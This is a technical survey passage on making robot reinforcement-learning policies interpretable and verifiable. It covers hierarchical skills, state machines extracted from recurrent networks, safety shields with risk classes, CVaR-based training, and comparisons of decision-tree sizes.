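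The weak point is how the probabilities are estimated. The theorem requires the success rate from the worst entry state, but Neary and colleagues estimate it in the labyrinth from 300 runs with random starts, which gives the average success rate. A skill could fail every time it starts in a corner that makes up 1 per cent of the entry set, and 300 random starts would still miss that corner with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the previous skill tends to end in that corner, the guarantee is wrong. The theorem also assumes that a skill stops as soon as it reaches its exit set. A robot that can't fully observe its own state needs some other signal that it has reached the set, such as a sensor in the doorway.

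### Planning across rooms with unknown dynamics

Neary and colleagues describe a skill by a single number. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) learn a small model of what happens inside each room as well. Their method must be given a map of how the rooms connect, but not a model of the rooms themselves. A workshop version, *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, gives the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse, where a floor plan is easy to get but it is impossible to model every forklift and worker.

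For each room and exit direction, the method trains an encoder, an abstract model and a policy together. The encoder assigns every state of the room to one of finitely many abstract states, and the abstract model predicts the probability of each next abstract state. The policy takes only the abstract state as input, so there is no large network to distill afterwards. A planner then uses the map and the success values computed in the abstract models to choose an exit for each room.

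The planner has to remember which door the robot came in through. In one example, a room has a bad state that the robot reaches under some policies when it enters by one door but not by another, and the planner has to choose a different exit for each of three entrances. Delgrange and colleagues prove that remembering the previous room is enough, provided the way the robot enters a room depends only on the door. The planner's model can then be very small. For example, a building with three rows of three rooms has 12 connecting doors, each usable in both directions, so the model needs 24 states plus one for failure.

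For each entrance, the model uses the average success value over the states in which the robot arrives there, whereas Neary and colleagues use the minimum. The average describes typical behaviour better, but it depends on where the robot arrives, and therefore on the planner and the other rooms' policies. Training in each room starts with the robot at a randomly chosen entrance and the room's moving opponents in arbitrary positions, but in the full building the opponents' positions may depend on what happened in earlier rooms.

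Two results address the accuracy of the abstract models. The first concerns a single room. Let L be the average difference between the real probabilities of the next abstract state and the predicted ones, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error in the computed success value is then at most

γL / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. To estimate L, the method runs the policy and records, at each step, the probability that the model gave to the abstract state that actually came next. One minus the average of these probabilities is, apart from a small sampling error, an upper bound on L. About 15,000 steps are enough to bring the sampling error below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence.

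In the experiments, the estimates of L for the four exit directions ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. With γ = 0.99, even the lowest estimate allows an error of about 48 in a value that always lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require L to be about 0.001. The estimates are high partly because they count randomness as model error. If two next abstract states are equally likely and the model correctly predicts this, L is zero but the estimate is 0.5. The estimate will therefore be high for rooms with randomly moving opponents even when the model is accurate.

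The second result extends the single-room bounds to the whole building. It requires training to cover every state the robot can reach after entering a room. It also multiplies the error by a factor that depends on how differently the robot enters rooms in training and in the building. The explicit version of this factor raises the largest ratio between the two entry probabilities to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of only 1.01 and 1,000 states, the factor is about 21,000. The theorem therefore gives conditions for reusing what was learned in single rooms, but its error bound is too loose to be useful for a building of realistic size.

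Dividing the environment into rooms controlled the robot much better than using a single network. The test used a grid world of nine rooms, each 20 by 20 cells, with 11 opponents. A standard deep reinforcement learning method hardly learned to reach the target, even with extra rewards for getting closer. The two-level controller reached it in 70 per cent of runs when it could survive two hits, and it needed only four policies, one per direction, for all nine rooms. Its success rate fell to under 3 per cent when it used the same four policies in 49 rooms with 47 opponents, even though it had more lives.

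Delgrange and colleagues' abstract model apparently greatly underestimated how long the trip through the nine-room building takes. With three lives, the model predicted a discounted value of 0.434, but the measured value was 0.010. The predicted value corresponds to certain arrival after about 83 steps, while the measured value, with 70 per cent success, corresponds to arrival after roughly 420. These figures don't support the paper's description of the predicted values as close to the observed ones.

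### Extracting a state machine from a recurrent network

A designer who supplies rooms and doors has already done much of the dividing. Another approach looks for discrete modes inside a trained recurrent network, which carries a memory vector from one step to the next. Memory lets a policy distinguish two rooms that produce the same sensor readings, but the vector is a list of continuous numbers with no obvious meaning.

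In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) convert a recurrent policy network into a finite-state machine in which every state has one fixed action. They run the network and record its memory vectors and its internal summaries of its observations. They then train a small compression network on each kind of record, with a middle layer that can only take the values −1, 0 and 1. They insert both compression networks into the original network, so that all memory and observations pass through the discrete code, and retrain briefly if the behaviour has changed. They run the modified network to build a table of which code follows which, then use a standard algorithm to merge equivalent states.

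In the Atari video games, the middle layer for memory had at least 64 units, which allows about 3 × 10³⁰ codes, but a Pong policy used fewer than 400. After merging, three states and ten observations were enough for a perfect score of 21. Each observation determined the next state regardless of the current state, so the machine didn't use memory. The machine for Bowling, by contrast, didn't use the screen and played a fixed opening followed by a loop.

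The conversion did not always preserve performance. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to 423 at best. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the converted network didn't press it. The compression networks learn to reproduce typical memory vectors, so they can lose a rare one on which the rest of the game depends. The table is also incomplete for verification because it contains only transitions that occurred in the recorded runs, so it may have no entry for a new observation in a given state.

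Two years later, a team including two of the same researchers questioned what the small machines mean. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that merging puts very different situations into one state, because the algorithm preserves only the outputs and takes no account of what is happening in the game. They therefore started from the large, unmerged machines and simplified only the diagram. For example, they replaced each chain of states without branching with a single arrow, which is in effect a skill that runs without feedback. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

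They then tested whether these decisions matter by removing branches one at a time. For each branch, they forced the machine to take the most common alternative and kept the change if the score held up.

| Task | States in the unmerged machine | Decision points before removal | Decision points after removal | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21 and 21 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 1,820 and 1,820 |
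| Cart-pole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500 and 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 204.9 and 197.3 |

All seven Atari policies ended up with no decisions to make and lost no points, so they could play a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen. In Pong, the one decision that stood out in the simplified diagram depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and either branch won the point. A map of the pixels that influenced this choice highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which looks like sensible play.

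The merged Pong machine reacts to every observation and the pruned one to none, yet both get a perfect score because the games were deterministic. If the same actions always lead to the same screens, a rule that reads the screen and a memorised sequence can produce identical behaviour. A robot's surroundings vary, so the control tasks are a better guide, and they gave mixed results. The cart-pole machine shrank to two decision points with an intuitive rule, which is to push left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold and then push right. The Lunar Lander machine kept 230 decision points. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, different episodes mostly produced different states, and they couldn't get an easily readable machine.

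### Writing the modes as a program

An extracted state has a single action, so it is too small a unit for most robot tasks. A state-machine policy gives each mode its own control law, often a linear formula, and states the conditions for switching between modes. For example, a car leaving a tight parking space starts in a mode that drives it forward and left until it is close to the car in front. A second mode reverses it to the right until it is close to the car behind. The car alternates between these modes until it has room to get out, and then a third mode straightens it in the lane.

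Because the two modes repeat in a loop, they also work in a tighter space that needs ten back-and-forth moves instead of three. A network trained only on roomy spaces lacks this structure. An engineer can also edit the state machine, for instance by making the car keep a larger gap before it changes direction. The car and its state machine together form a hybrid system, in which continuous motion alternates with discrete switches. Verification tools for such systems can follow every possible trajectory through a limited number of mode changes.

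State machines are one kind of programmatic policy, meaning a policy written as a short program. Other programmatic policies can process lists of varying length. A robot in a crowd might use the rule "find the nearest robot ahead of me and steer away from it", which works for five robots or fifty. A decision tree would need a fixed set of variables for each robot.

Programs are hard to train with gradient methods for the same reason decision trees are. A common solution is to train a network, then search for a program that imitates it, much as VIPER does with trees. For state machines, the teacher being imitated can instead be a sequence of modes without loops. Training makes repeated modes in the sequence more alike until it can merge them into a loop.

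The upper level can also be a decision tree whose leaves are skills instead of actions. This avoids the problem of continuous outputs described earlier, because the tree only has to choose between skills such as "approach the door" and "back away from the wall", not approximate a motor force. The tree may be short enough to read, but each skill is usually still a neural network, so a reader can see which skill the robot will use but can't tell from the tree what that skill will do.

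Behaviour trees come from video games and are now common in robotics. Their leaves are skills and conditions, each of which returns success, failure or "still running". The inner nodes determine the order in which the leaves run. A sequence node goes through its children until one fails, and a fallback node goes through them until one succeeds. For the three rooms, a fallback node might first check whether the robot is already at the target, then try a sequence of "door open?" and "cross the room", and call for help if that fails. The controller repeats these checks many times a second, so if someone pushes the robot back through a door, a well-designed tree returns to the earlier step. A state machine would need an explicit transition for that case.

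All of these forms still need contracts. For example, when a skill in a behaviour tree reports success, the tree moves on to the next skill even if the robot is moving too fast or is too far from the middle of the doorway for that next skill to work.

### Small networks joined by linear rules

Another way to divide a policy is to split up the calculation that produces each action. Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *MAGNets*, add a narrow extra layer just before the output of the policy network and train the network as usual. They then record the states the policy visits and the value of each unit in the narrow layer. For each unit that isn't always zero, they train a separate small network to reproduce its value from the state. Finally, they combine the small networks using the weights of the original output layer.

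For the mountain-car task, this gives four small networks, M₂ to M₅, and three rules, one for each action. The first is

r₁ = −1.261M₂ − 1.258M₃ + 1.243M₄ − 1.206M₅ + 0.524

The car takes the action whose rule gives the highest value. Dey and colleagues call these formulas a rule list and the policy interpretable, but a rule list normally consists of if-then statements that a person can follow. In this policy, M₂ to M₅ are networks whose outputs have no assigned meaning, and every action depends on all of them. The rules are also not skills, because the policy re-evaluates them at every step.

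Dividing the policy among small networks makes it easier to check and lets it run on simpler hardware. Each network has at most 16 units, and the policies for two of the tasks run on an Arduino Uno, a basic circuit board without enough memory for the original networks. In most of the 16 simulated tasks, the group's return stayed within about 5 per cent of the original's. A single small network trained by imitation often did much worse. On the half-cheetah, it scored −92, compared with 4,570 for the group and 4,807 for the original. However, that single network was only as large as one member of the group, so part of the group's advantage comes from its larger total size.

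To check a policy, Dey and colleagues divide the state space into boxes and use Sherlock to compute the range of outputs that each small network can produce in each box. Mountain car has 252 boxes, from 18 position intervals and 14 velocity intervals. In most of them, only one action is possible, and the method can split the others further. The check covers a single step, so it shows which actions the car may take in each box but not where it ends up.

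Splitting the network also makes the check less precise. Suppose two small networks both output x, and a rule subtracts one output from the other, so the result is always zero. If x lies between 0 and 1 and the tool computes the two ranges separately, the result appears to be anywhere from −1 to 1. This over-approximation is safe because it includes every possible result, but the tool has to split more boxes.

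### Plans written by a language model

A language model can also supply the upper level by turning a plain-language instruction into a sequence of skills. This plan may leave out a step or break a rule, but it is finite and discrete, so a model checker can test it before the robot moves.

Manganaris and colleagues give an example of a specification that would suit this purpose. A robot works in a building with two offices O₁ and O₂, a conference room C and a break room B. It must keep returning to both offices, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once:

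□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(busy → ¬C) ∧ ◇B

Here □◇ means "again and again, forever". Suppose the language model proposes going back and forth between the two offices. The checker combines this plan with a map of the building and an automaton, a small machine that tracks which parts of the specification the robot has fulfilled. It finds that the plan can run forever without reaching B and returns that loop as a counterexample, which the language model can then use to revise the plan. If the revised plan goes through the conference room to the break room without first checking whether the conference room is free, the checker rejects it too.

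The check is reliable only if the formula expresses the intended rule. Manganaris and colleagues print the conference-room rule without brackets, as □ busy → ¬C. By the usual convention, □ then applies only to "busy", so the formula means that if the room is busy forever, the robot isn't in it at the first moment. Almost any plan satisfies this formula. A language model that translates instructions into logic can easily make the same kind of mistake, and the checker will then approve a plan that breaks the intended rule.

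The checker also relies on the map, and on the robot's ability to tell whether it is in an office and whether the conference room is busy. If a camera misses someone sitting in the corner, the robot can interrupt a meeting while following a verified plan. The plan also treats every skill as if it always worked. "Go to office 1" is a single step for the checker, but on the robot it may be a neural network that has to steer the robot past chairs and people.

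The gap grows with the length of the plan. The specification above requires visits that never stop, and a correct plan satisfies it with certainty. But if each skill is guaranteed to work only with probability 0.99, the guaranteed chance that none has failed drops below one half after 69 skills, or less than six hours at five minutes per trip. The plan therefore also has to specify what the robot does when a skill fails.

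## How can a policy be organised by risk?

A policy can also be divided by how much danger the robot is in. In open space any action may be acceptable, near an obstacle only some are, and in a tight corner the robot may have to take the least bad one. This division can describe a shield instead of the neural network, which stays unchanged. A shield is a separate component that blocks or replaces the policy's unsafe actions while the robot runs.

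### How a shield works

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to attach a shield. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the policy chose and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both need a specification and a model of the dynamics, though the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. For a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, the model must include the buildings and the wind but not the address on the package.

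The strictest shields treat the surroundings as an opponent. The shield marks a cell as lost if the wind could push the drone from there into a building whatever the drone does. It then works backwards, marking every cell from which the wind could force the drone into a lost one, and blocks all actions that might lead to a lost cell. This rules out every collision in the model, but it treats rare gusts the same as common ones.

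Probabilistic shields instead allow an action if the probability of a later violation stays within a threshold. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' simulations, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone, and the shield assessed risk over the next 20 steps. The drone learned to fly around the buildings when the threshold was zero, and between them when it was 0.03 or 0.05. At the two higher thresholds, it also learned faster and earned more reward than with a threshold of zero or no shield.

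The number of steps matters because small risks add up over a long plan. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing at each step, a robot has a 99 per cent chance of crashing within 5,000 steps.

A shield is usually a large table that lists the allowed actions for every state, and it is no easier to read than a network. Turning the table into a single decision tree often doesn't help enough, because each leaf has to hold a set of allowed actions, and four actions already give 16 possible sets. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the explanation into three levels: how much danger the robot is in, which actions the shield allows, and why it blocks a particular action.

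### The risk of a state and of an action

Risk here means the probability of a safety violation within the next h steps. The risk of a state s assumes that the robot behaves as safely as it can from then on:

risk(s, h) = the minimum, over all policies, of P(violation within h steps from s)

The risk of an action a in s is the average risk of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

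risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′

A model checker can compute both for every state. It starts with h = 0, where the risk is 1 in states that already violate the specification and 0 in all others, and then increases h one step at a time.

Both formulas assume the safest possible behaviour after the first action, so they measure the danger that the robot can no longer avoid and don't predict how often the neural policy will crash.

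The user chooses one threshold, ε, for the highest acceptable risk of an action. This threshold produces all four classes of state:

| Class | Condition | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action has a risk of at most ε | Every action |
| Critical | Some actions have a risk of at most ε and others exceed it | The actions with a risk of at most ε |
| Dangerous | Every action exceeds ε, but no violation has happened yet | Only the least risky action |
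| Unsafe | The state already violates the specification | Nothing |

The risk of a state that is not yet unsafe equals the risk of its least risky action. A state is therefore dangerous exactly when its risk exceeds ε. Designers can also choose a fixed emergency action, such as braking, for dangerous states.

### One tile on a frozen lake

In Frozen Lake, a standard test environment, a robot must cross a grid of icy tiles without falling into a hole. Each move has a 0.05 probability of slipping in an unintended direction. Rieder and colleagues set ε to 0.075 and put no limit on the number of steps. Having no limit presumably works because the episode ends at the goal, so the robot doesn't keep slipping forever.

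Suppose the robot is on a tile with a hole to the east. The tiles to the west and south have risks of 0.01 and 0.03, and the tile to the north is a dead end with holes on its other three sides. If the three possible slips are equally likely, the four moves have these risks:

| Move | Risk | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| West | 0.028 | Allows |
| South | 0.047 | Allows |
| North | 0.090 | Blocks |
| East | 0.952 | Blocks |

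The tile is therefore critical. The least risky move in the dead end is back south, with a risk of 0.95 × 0.028 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.077. That is just above the threshold, so the dead end is dangerous and the shield allows only this move. The robot can enter the dead end even if it obeys the shield, because a move west from the first tile slips north about once in 60 attempts.

The classes depend on the threshold as much as on the ice. With ε = 0.08, the dead end would be only critical, and with ε = 0.02, the first tile would be dangerous too.

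### Three levels of explanation

Rieder and colleagues introduce the levels with an example in which a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. An operator asks why the car may not keep its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that only braking is allowed because the distance is less than 5 metres. The third shows that keeping the speed would take the car to position 5, where even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

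The first level is a single decision tree, built before the robot runs, that sorts all states into the four classes. Besides the raw state variables, it can test quantities that an engineer supplies. For Frozen Lake, these were the distances to the nearest hole, both overall and in each direction. One test on a distance can replace many tests on coordinates, so the tree's size depends heavily on which quantities the engineer supplies. In a driving task with three lanes and variable speed, the first-level tree was large because it had to cover special cases, such as a car that can move to the right-hand lane and still brake in time. Rieder and colleagues note that an extra test for these cases would shrink the tree drastically, but someone has to know the task well enough to write it.

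The second level is a local tree, built on request while the robot runs. It covers only the states in the first-level leaf that contains the current state, and each of its own leaves holds a set of allowed actions. For the dangerous tiles in one Frozen Lake grid, the local tree amounts to moving east if the distance to a hole in that direction permits it, and otherwise heading for the nearest safe tile. Learning a tree took about two seconds on a laptop, which is fast enough to answer a question but usually too slow to choose a robot's next action, so the shield still uses the table.

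The third level is an execution tree, which shows what could happen after a blocked action. It takes four steps to build:

1. Fix the behaviour. The robot takes the blocked action once and the least risky action at every later step, so only chance remains.
2. List the paths that end in a violation, starting with the most probable. The algorithm converts probabilities into distances, so that the most probable path is the shortest, and then applies a standard method for finding shortest paths.
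3. Stop when the total probability of the listed paths exceeds ε.
4. Merge paths that begin in the same way, which turns the list into a tree.

For the move north in the example above, the most probable path is a slip straight into the eastern hole, with probability 0.017. In the next three paths, each with probability 0.016, the robot reaches the dead end and slips into one of its three holes on the way back. In the fifth, with probability 0.015, the robot gets back safely, tries to go west and slips into the eastern hole. Together these five paths have a probability of 0.079, which is enough to show that the move exceeds the threshold.

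In Rieder and colleagues' own grid, the shield blocks a move north at position (6, 7). The paths in the execution tree have a total probability of 0.08, which exceeds the permitted 0.075. The tree lists paths only until their total passes the threshold, so 0.08 is a lower bound on the risk of the move. In the example above, the listed paths add up to 0.079, but the full risk is 0.090.

### What the trees leave unexplained

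The trees explain the shield but not the neural policy inside it. In a safe state the shield allows every action, so the trees cannot explain why the network turned left rather than right. For example, a shield against collisions would allow every turn of the Turtlebot stuck in its left-right loop, so the shield's trees could not explain the loop.

Rieder and colleagues accept this because keeping the network as the decision-maker "preserves both optimality and scalability". Distilled trees often earn a lower return than the network. Exact methods for finding small trees need a finite model of the whole task, whereas a shield needs a model only of the parts that affect safety. "Optimality" can only mean the best return among the policies that the shield permits, since a shield may block the most rewarding route. But a shield can also help the network learn. In Frozen Lake, the agent learned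 to reach the goal only when shielded; without the shield, it stayed near its starting point.

The first-level tree is also more faithful than a distilled policy, because the algorithm keeps splitting until every leaf contains states of a single class. The tree therefore classifies every state in the model correctly, and it can be orders of magnitude smaller than the table. However, the model can be inaccurate. In the three-lane driving task with variable speed, a threshold of zero should have ruled out all crashes, but a few still happened during shielded training. Rieder and colleagues attribute them to inaccuracies in the world model.

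Scale is another limit. Könighofer and colleagues report that shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, but Marzari and colleagues find that most demonstrations of shielded policies use small, discrete tasks.

### Limiting each action doesn't limit the total

A robot can fall into a hole in more than 7.5 per cent of its runs even if the shield applies a threshold of 0.075 to each action. Könighofer and colleagues show why with a robot that chooses four times in a row between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which leads to a violation with probability 0.1. If the threshold is 0.1, the shield allows B every time, because the robot could still choose A from then on. A policy that always chooses B violates the specification with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. Rieder and colleagues' shield evaluates each action in the same way, so it has the same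 weakness.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can always keep every policy's total probability of a violation within a limit without ever interfering with a policy that already respects it. In their five-state counterexample, a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers one harmless action and one that certainly ends in a violation, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the bad action only in the first room respects the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the second. A shield that never interferes with either policy must allow the bad action in both rooms, so it also allows a policy that takes it in both and always ends in a violation.

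When the robot chooses the bad action in the first room, the shield has no information about what the policy would do in the second. Blocking the action may interfere with an acceptable policy, but allowing it in both rooms makes the total risk 1. The shield therefore has to assign the risk to one of the rooms in advance.

Heck and colleagues build shields that do this. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add choices from recorded runs, one at a time, as long as the worst policy the shield allows stays within the limit. Each choice includes the history that led to it, so the shield may allow an action after a cautious start and block the same action after a reckless one. The table gives their results for a simulated delivery drone with a reckless policy and a limit of 0.2.

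| Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Only the safest actions | 0.000 | 21% |
| Fixed limit on the extra risk of each action | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built from recorded runs, with history | 0.200 | 66% |
| Built from recorded runs, without history | 0.054 | 24% |

The limit on each action had no effect here, while the shield with history used the full allowance without exceeding it. However, a shield with history is harder to explain, because the same tile may be critical in one run and safe in another, and a tree that tests only the current state can't represent that. The shield without history would suit Rieder and colleagues' trees, but in this task it allowed hardly more than the strictest shield.

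### A learned estimate of future cost

Other methods estimate risk from experience instead of computing it from a model. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) trains a critic to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action. This risk is an expected safety cost, not a probability. The two are equal if a violation has a cost of 1, ends the episode and is not discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 100 steps away counts for only 0.37.

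In ProSh, the robot has a risk budget, which is the expected cost it may still incur. The policy proposes a probability and a share of the budget for each action. If the proposal's expected cost exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the action the critic estimates to be safest, with just enough probability to bring the expected cost back within the budget. This can give better results than blocking costly actions outright. In one small example with a cost limit of 0.5, the best policy takes the rewarding but costly action half the time, whereas a classical shield would never allow it.

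The method needs no model of the dynamics and works with continuous states and actions, but its guarantee is weaker. The bound on expected cost depends on the critic's accuracy and applies only to the average over many runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, under its own guarantee too, a single run can exceed the permitted average cost. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a limit on expected cost cannot certify an individual action. Without a model, the method also cannot produce an execution tree, because listing the tree's paths requires transition probabilities.

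### Equal averages, different worst cases

*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rescue robot in rubble. If the robot plans for the worst case, it may find no acceptable path, but if it plans for the average, it may take a route that occasionally ends the mission, because an average can hide rare disasters. Tail measures are a compromise because they are based on only the worst few per cent of outcomes.

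Suppose the penalty for a run is the number of steps the robot spends too close to an obstacle. Policy A has a penalty of 2 in every run. In 95 runs out of 100, policy B has a penalty of 1, and in the other five it has a penalty of 21.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 2 | 2 |
| Value at risk, worst 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 10% | 2 | 11 |
| Worst case | 2 | 21 |

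Value at risk is the cost that the robot stays within in 90 per cent of runs. By this measure B looks better than A, because the measure ignores how bad the remaining runs are. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst 10 per cent of runs. For B, these are the five runs that cost 21 and five that cost 1, so the mean is 11. For a general cost X and a worst fraction β, the formula is

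CVaR(X) = the minimum over z of z + E[max(0, X − z)] / β

For policy B, the minimum is at z = 1, which gives 1 + (0.05 × 20) / 0.1 = 11. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) proposes six axioms for measures of risk in robotics. It recommends measures that satisfy all six, such as CVaR, over value at risk.

CVaR is useful only if some violations are worse than others. If a run's loss is 1 when it crashes and 0 when it doesn't, and the crash probability p is below β, CVaR is simply p/β, which ranks policies exactly as p does. Rieder and colleagues' risk is a probability of this kind, so it doesn't distinguish brushing a wall from hitting it at full speed.

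### Robots trained against the worst outcomes

Most work from 2025 and 2026 that applies a tail measure to a robot policy uses it to train or correct a controller, and little seems to use it to simplify or verify the policy. *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026) trains an underwater robot to avoid the worst outcomes, for example by shortening long journeys with a full load. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses bounds on CVaR, estimated from samples, to build a safety controller. Earlier researchers used such bounds to check an existing controller.

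The closest match is VIA, which He, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* as the first method to combine CVaR training with reachability verification for robot navigation. During training, they limit the mean cost of the worst 10 per cent of runs. Afterwards, they compute guaranteed bounds on the actions the network can output in each visited state if its observations are slightly wrong. They then simulate nine actions from within these bounds, each for one control interval. The safety rate is the share of states in which none of the nine leads to a collision.

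In simulation, VIA reached the goal in 98.3 per cent of runs and had a safety rate of 99.1 per cent. A method that limits only the average cost had a safety rate of 97.4 per cent, although its average cost was lower, at 1.17 compared with 1.52. He and colleagues conclude that verification can find risks that the average cost doesn't reveal. But the costs varied between training runs by about 1.5 in either direction, so the difference in cost may be due to chance. The results also don't show that a CVaR limit makes a policy easier to verify. Two other methods with such a limit had safety rates of 94.1 and 95.6 per cent, lower than the 98.4 per cent for a policy trained without any safety limit.

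He and colleagues state that the safety rate is not a formal proof of closed-loop safety. In their test on a real robot, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal, the collision rate rose from 1.7 to 8.0 per cent over 500 trials, but the safety rate stayed almost the same, at 99.2 per cent. Because the verification tool can't handle large networks, the method trains a small one from the start, with hidden layers of 26 units, rather than simplifying a large policy.

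Sorting states into risk classes by CVaR would require the remaining cost budget as an extra variable, because how bad a run turns out depends partly on the cost it has already incurred. VIA's network therefore takes this budget as an additional input. A readable tree would also have to test the budget, and the same position could then be safe early in a run and critical later.

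## How much simpler does the policy become, and what performance is lost?

A decision tree can reproduce every decision of a shield and have several hundred times fewer nodes than the shield's lookup table has entries. Neural policies are harder to simplify. On easy tasks, a tree with a handful of nodes achieves as much return as the network, but for simulated running and walking robots, even trees with thousands of nodes achieve less. Researchers report size in nodes, leaves, depth, table entries, regions, parameters or rule lengths, and most of these units can't be converted into one another.

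### What the units count

A decision tree's nodes are its tests and its leaves. If every test has two outcomes, a tree with n tests has n + 1 leaves, and so 2n + 1 nodes. The drone controllers in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have about 1,800 tests each, and therefore about 3,600 nodes each. A tree's depth is the largest number of tests between its top and a leaf. At depth 15, each of a drone's actions depends on at most 15 tests, but a reader has to go through all 3,600 nodes to know the whole policy.

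A lookup table grows with the number of states, which depends on how finely an engineer divides the state space. Recording a distance in half metres instead of metres doubles the size of the table, but a tree that tests "distance ≤ 5 metres" stays the same size. Part of any reduction in size from table to tree is therefore due to how finely the table divides the states.

A region in a Voronoi policy has many more parameters than a leaf in a tree. For a walking robot with 24 state variables and four motors, each region needs 24 numbers for its reference point and 100 for its linear controller. Parameter count is the only measure of size that applies to both networks and trees, but it is a poor guide to readability. The Turtlebot's network is unreadable even though it has only 483 parameters.

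None of these units measures the computation needed to evaluate a test. For example, "distance to the nearest hole ≤ 1" counts as a single node even if computing that distance requires searching through all the holes.

Returns are also hard to compare between tasks. A loss of 90 points hardly matters on the half-cheetah task, where returns are in the thousands, but it is nearly the whole return on the mountain-car task. On the pendulum task, where all returns are negative, a percentage of the network's return has no clear meaning.

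### From a shield's table to trees

Rieder and colleagues measured their shields in three forms: a lookup table, a single tree, and a hierarchy with a top tree for the risk classes and local trees for the allowed actions. The highway tasks involve a car among slower traffic, and the taxiing tasks involve an aircraft that must stay near a centre line.

| Task | Table entries | Single tree (nodes) | Top tree (nodes) | Average local tree (nodes) |
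|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree. In the largest case, 232,216 entries become 555 nodes, a factor of 418. With the hierarchy, an operator who asks about one state sees only the top tree and one local tree. Together these average about 102 nodes, a further reduction by a factor of 5.4. In the three-lane task with fixed speed, the hierarchy gives no further reduction, because the single tree has 18 nodes and the top and local trees together average 19.5. Across the six tasks, the top tree and one local tree are together smaller than the single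 tree in three and slightly larger in the other three.

The average also understates the size of the whole hierarchy, because every critical or dangerous leaf of the top tree has its own local tree. A top tree with 57 nodes has 29 leaves. If 12 of them each have a local tree of average size, the hierarchy has about 598 nodes, more than the single tree.

For the two-lane task with variable speed, the top tree has nine nodes, five of them leaves. At least one leaf is safe and one is unsafe, and these need no local tree, so there are at most three local trees. Rieder and colleagues report that one local tree has 81 nodes and the others are small. Since the local trees average 33 nodes, there must be exactly three, with 99 nodes in total. The whole hierarchy therefore has 108 nodes, compared with 113 for the single tree, so it mostly rearranges the same content. An operator whose question leads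 to the 81-node tree gains little from the hierarchy.

For the three-lane task with variable speed, the paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes of just under 70 nodes for the top tree and 36 for the average local tree, though the total is nearly the same.

This simplification costs no return, because the trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly. Any effect on performance comes from the shield itself.

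### VIPER's trees and what came after

The best-known early figures for neural policies come from Bastani and colleagues' 2018 work on Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. VIPER needed a tree of 31 nodes to tie with the opponent, 127 to score 20 and 769 to score a perfect 21. DAgger needed 127, 3,459 and 7,967 nodes for the same scores. Raising VIPER's score from 20 to 21 took far more nodes than raising it from 0 to 20, and made the tree six times as large.

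For cart-pole, VIPER produced a tree with only three nodes, one test and two leaves, which kept the pole up for all 200 steps. At the other extreme, the half-cheetah tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, 4 per cent less than the network's 4,189. It is doubtful whether this tree is simpler than the network. If each leaf holds a force for each of the robot's six joints, the tree stores about 39,000 numbers, while a network with two layers of 64 units, a common choice for this task, has about 5,700 parameters.

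Later results suggest that such sizes depend on the method as much as on the task. For example, Danesh and colleagues won Pong with a fixed sequence of actions, which requires no tests. On a longer version of cart-pole with a maximum score of 500, trees that Marton and colleagues distilled with depth limits of five and eight scored only 446 and 476. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a cart-pole tree with a limit of 1,024 leaves grew much larger than the task required and scored 488. Pruning then reduced it to six leaves with no loss of performance. A reported size is therefore an upper limit on the size a task requires, which is sometimes much smaller.

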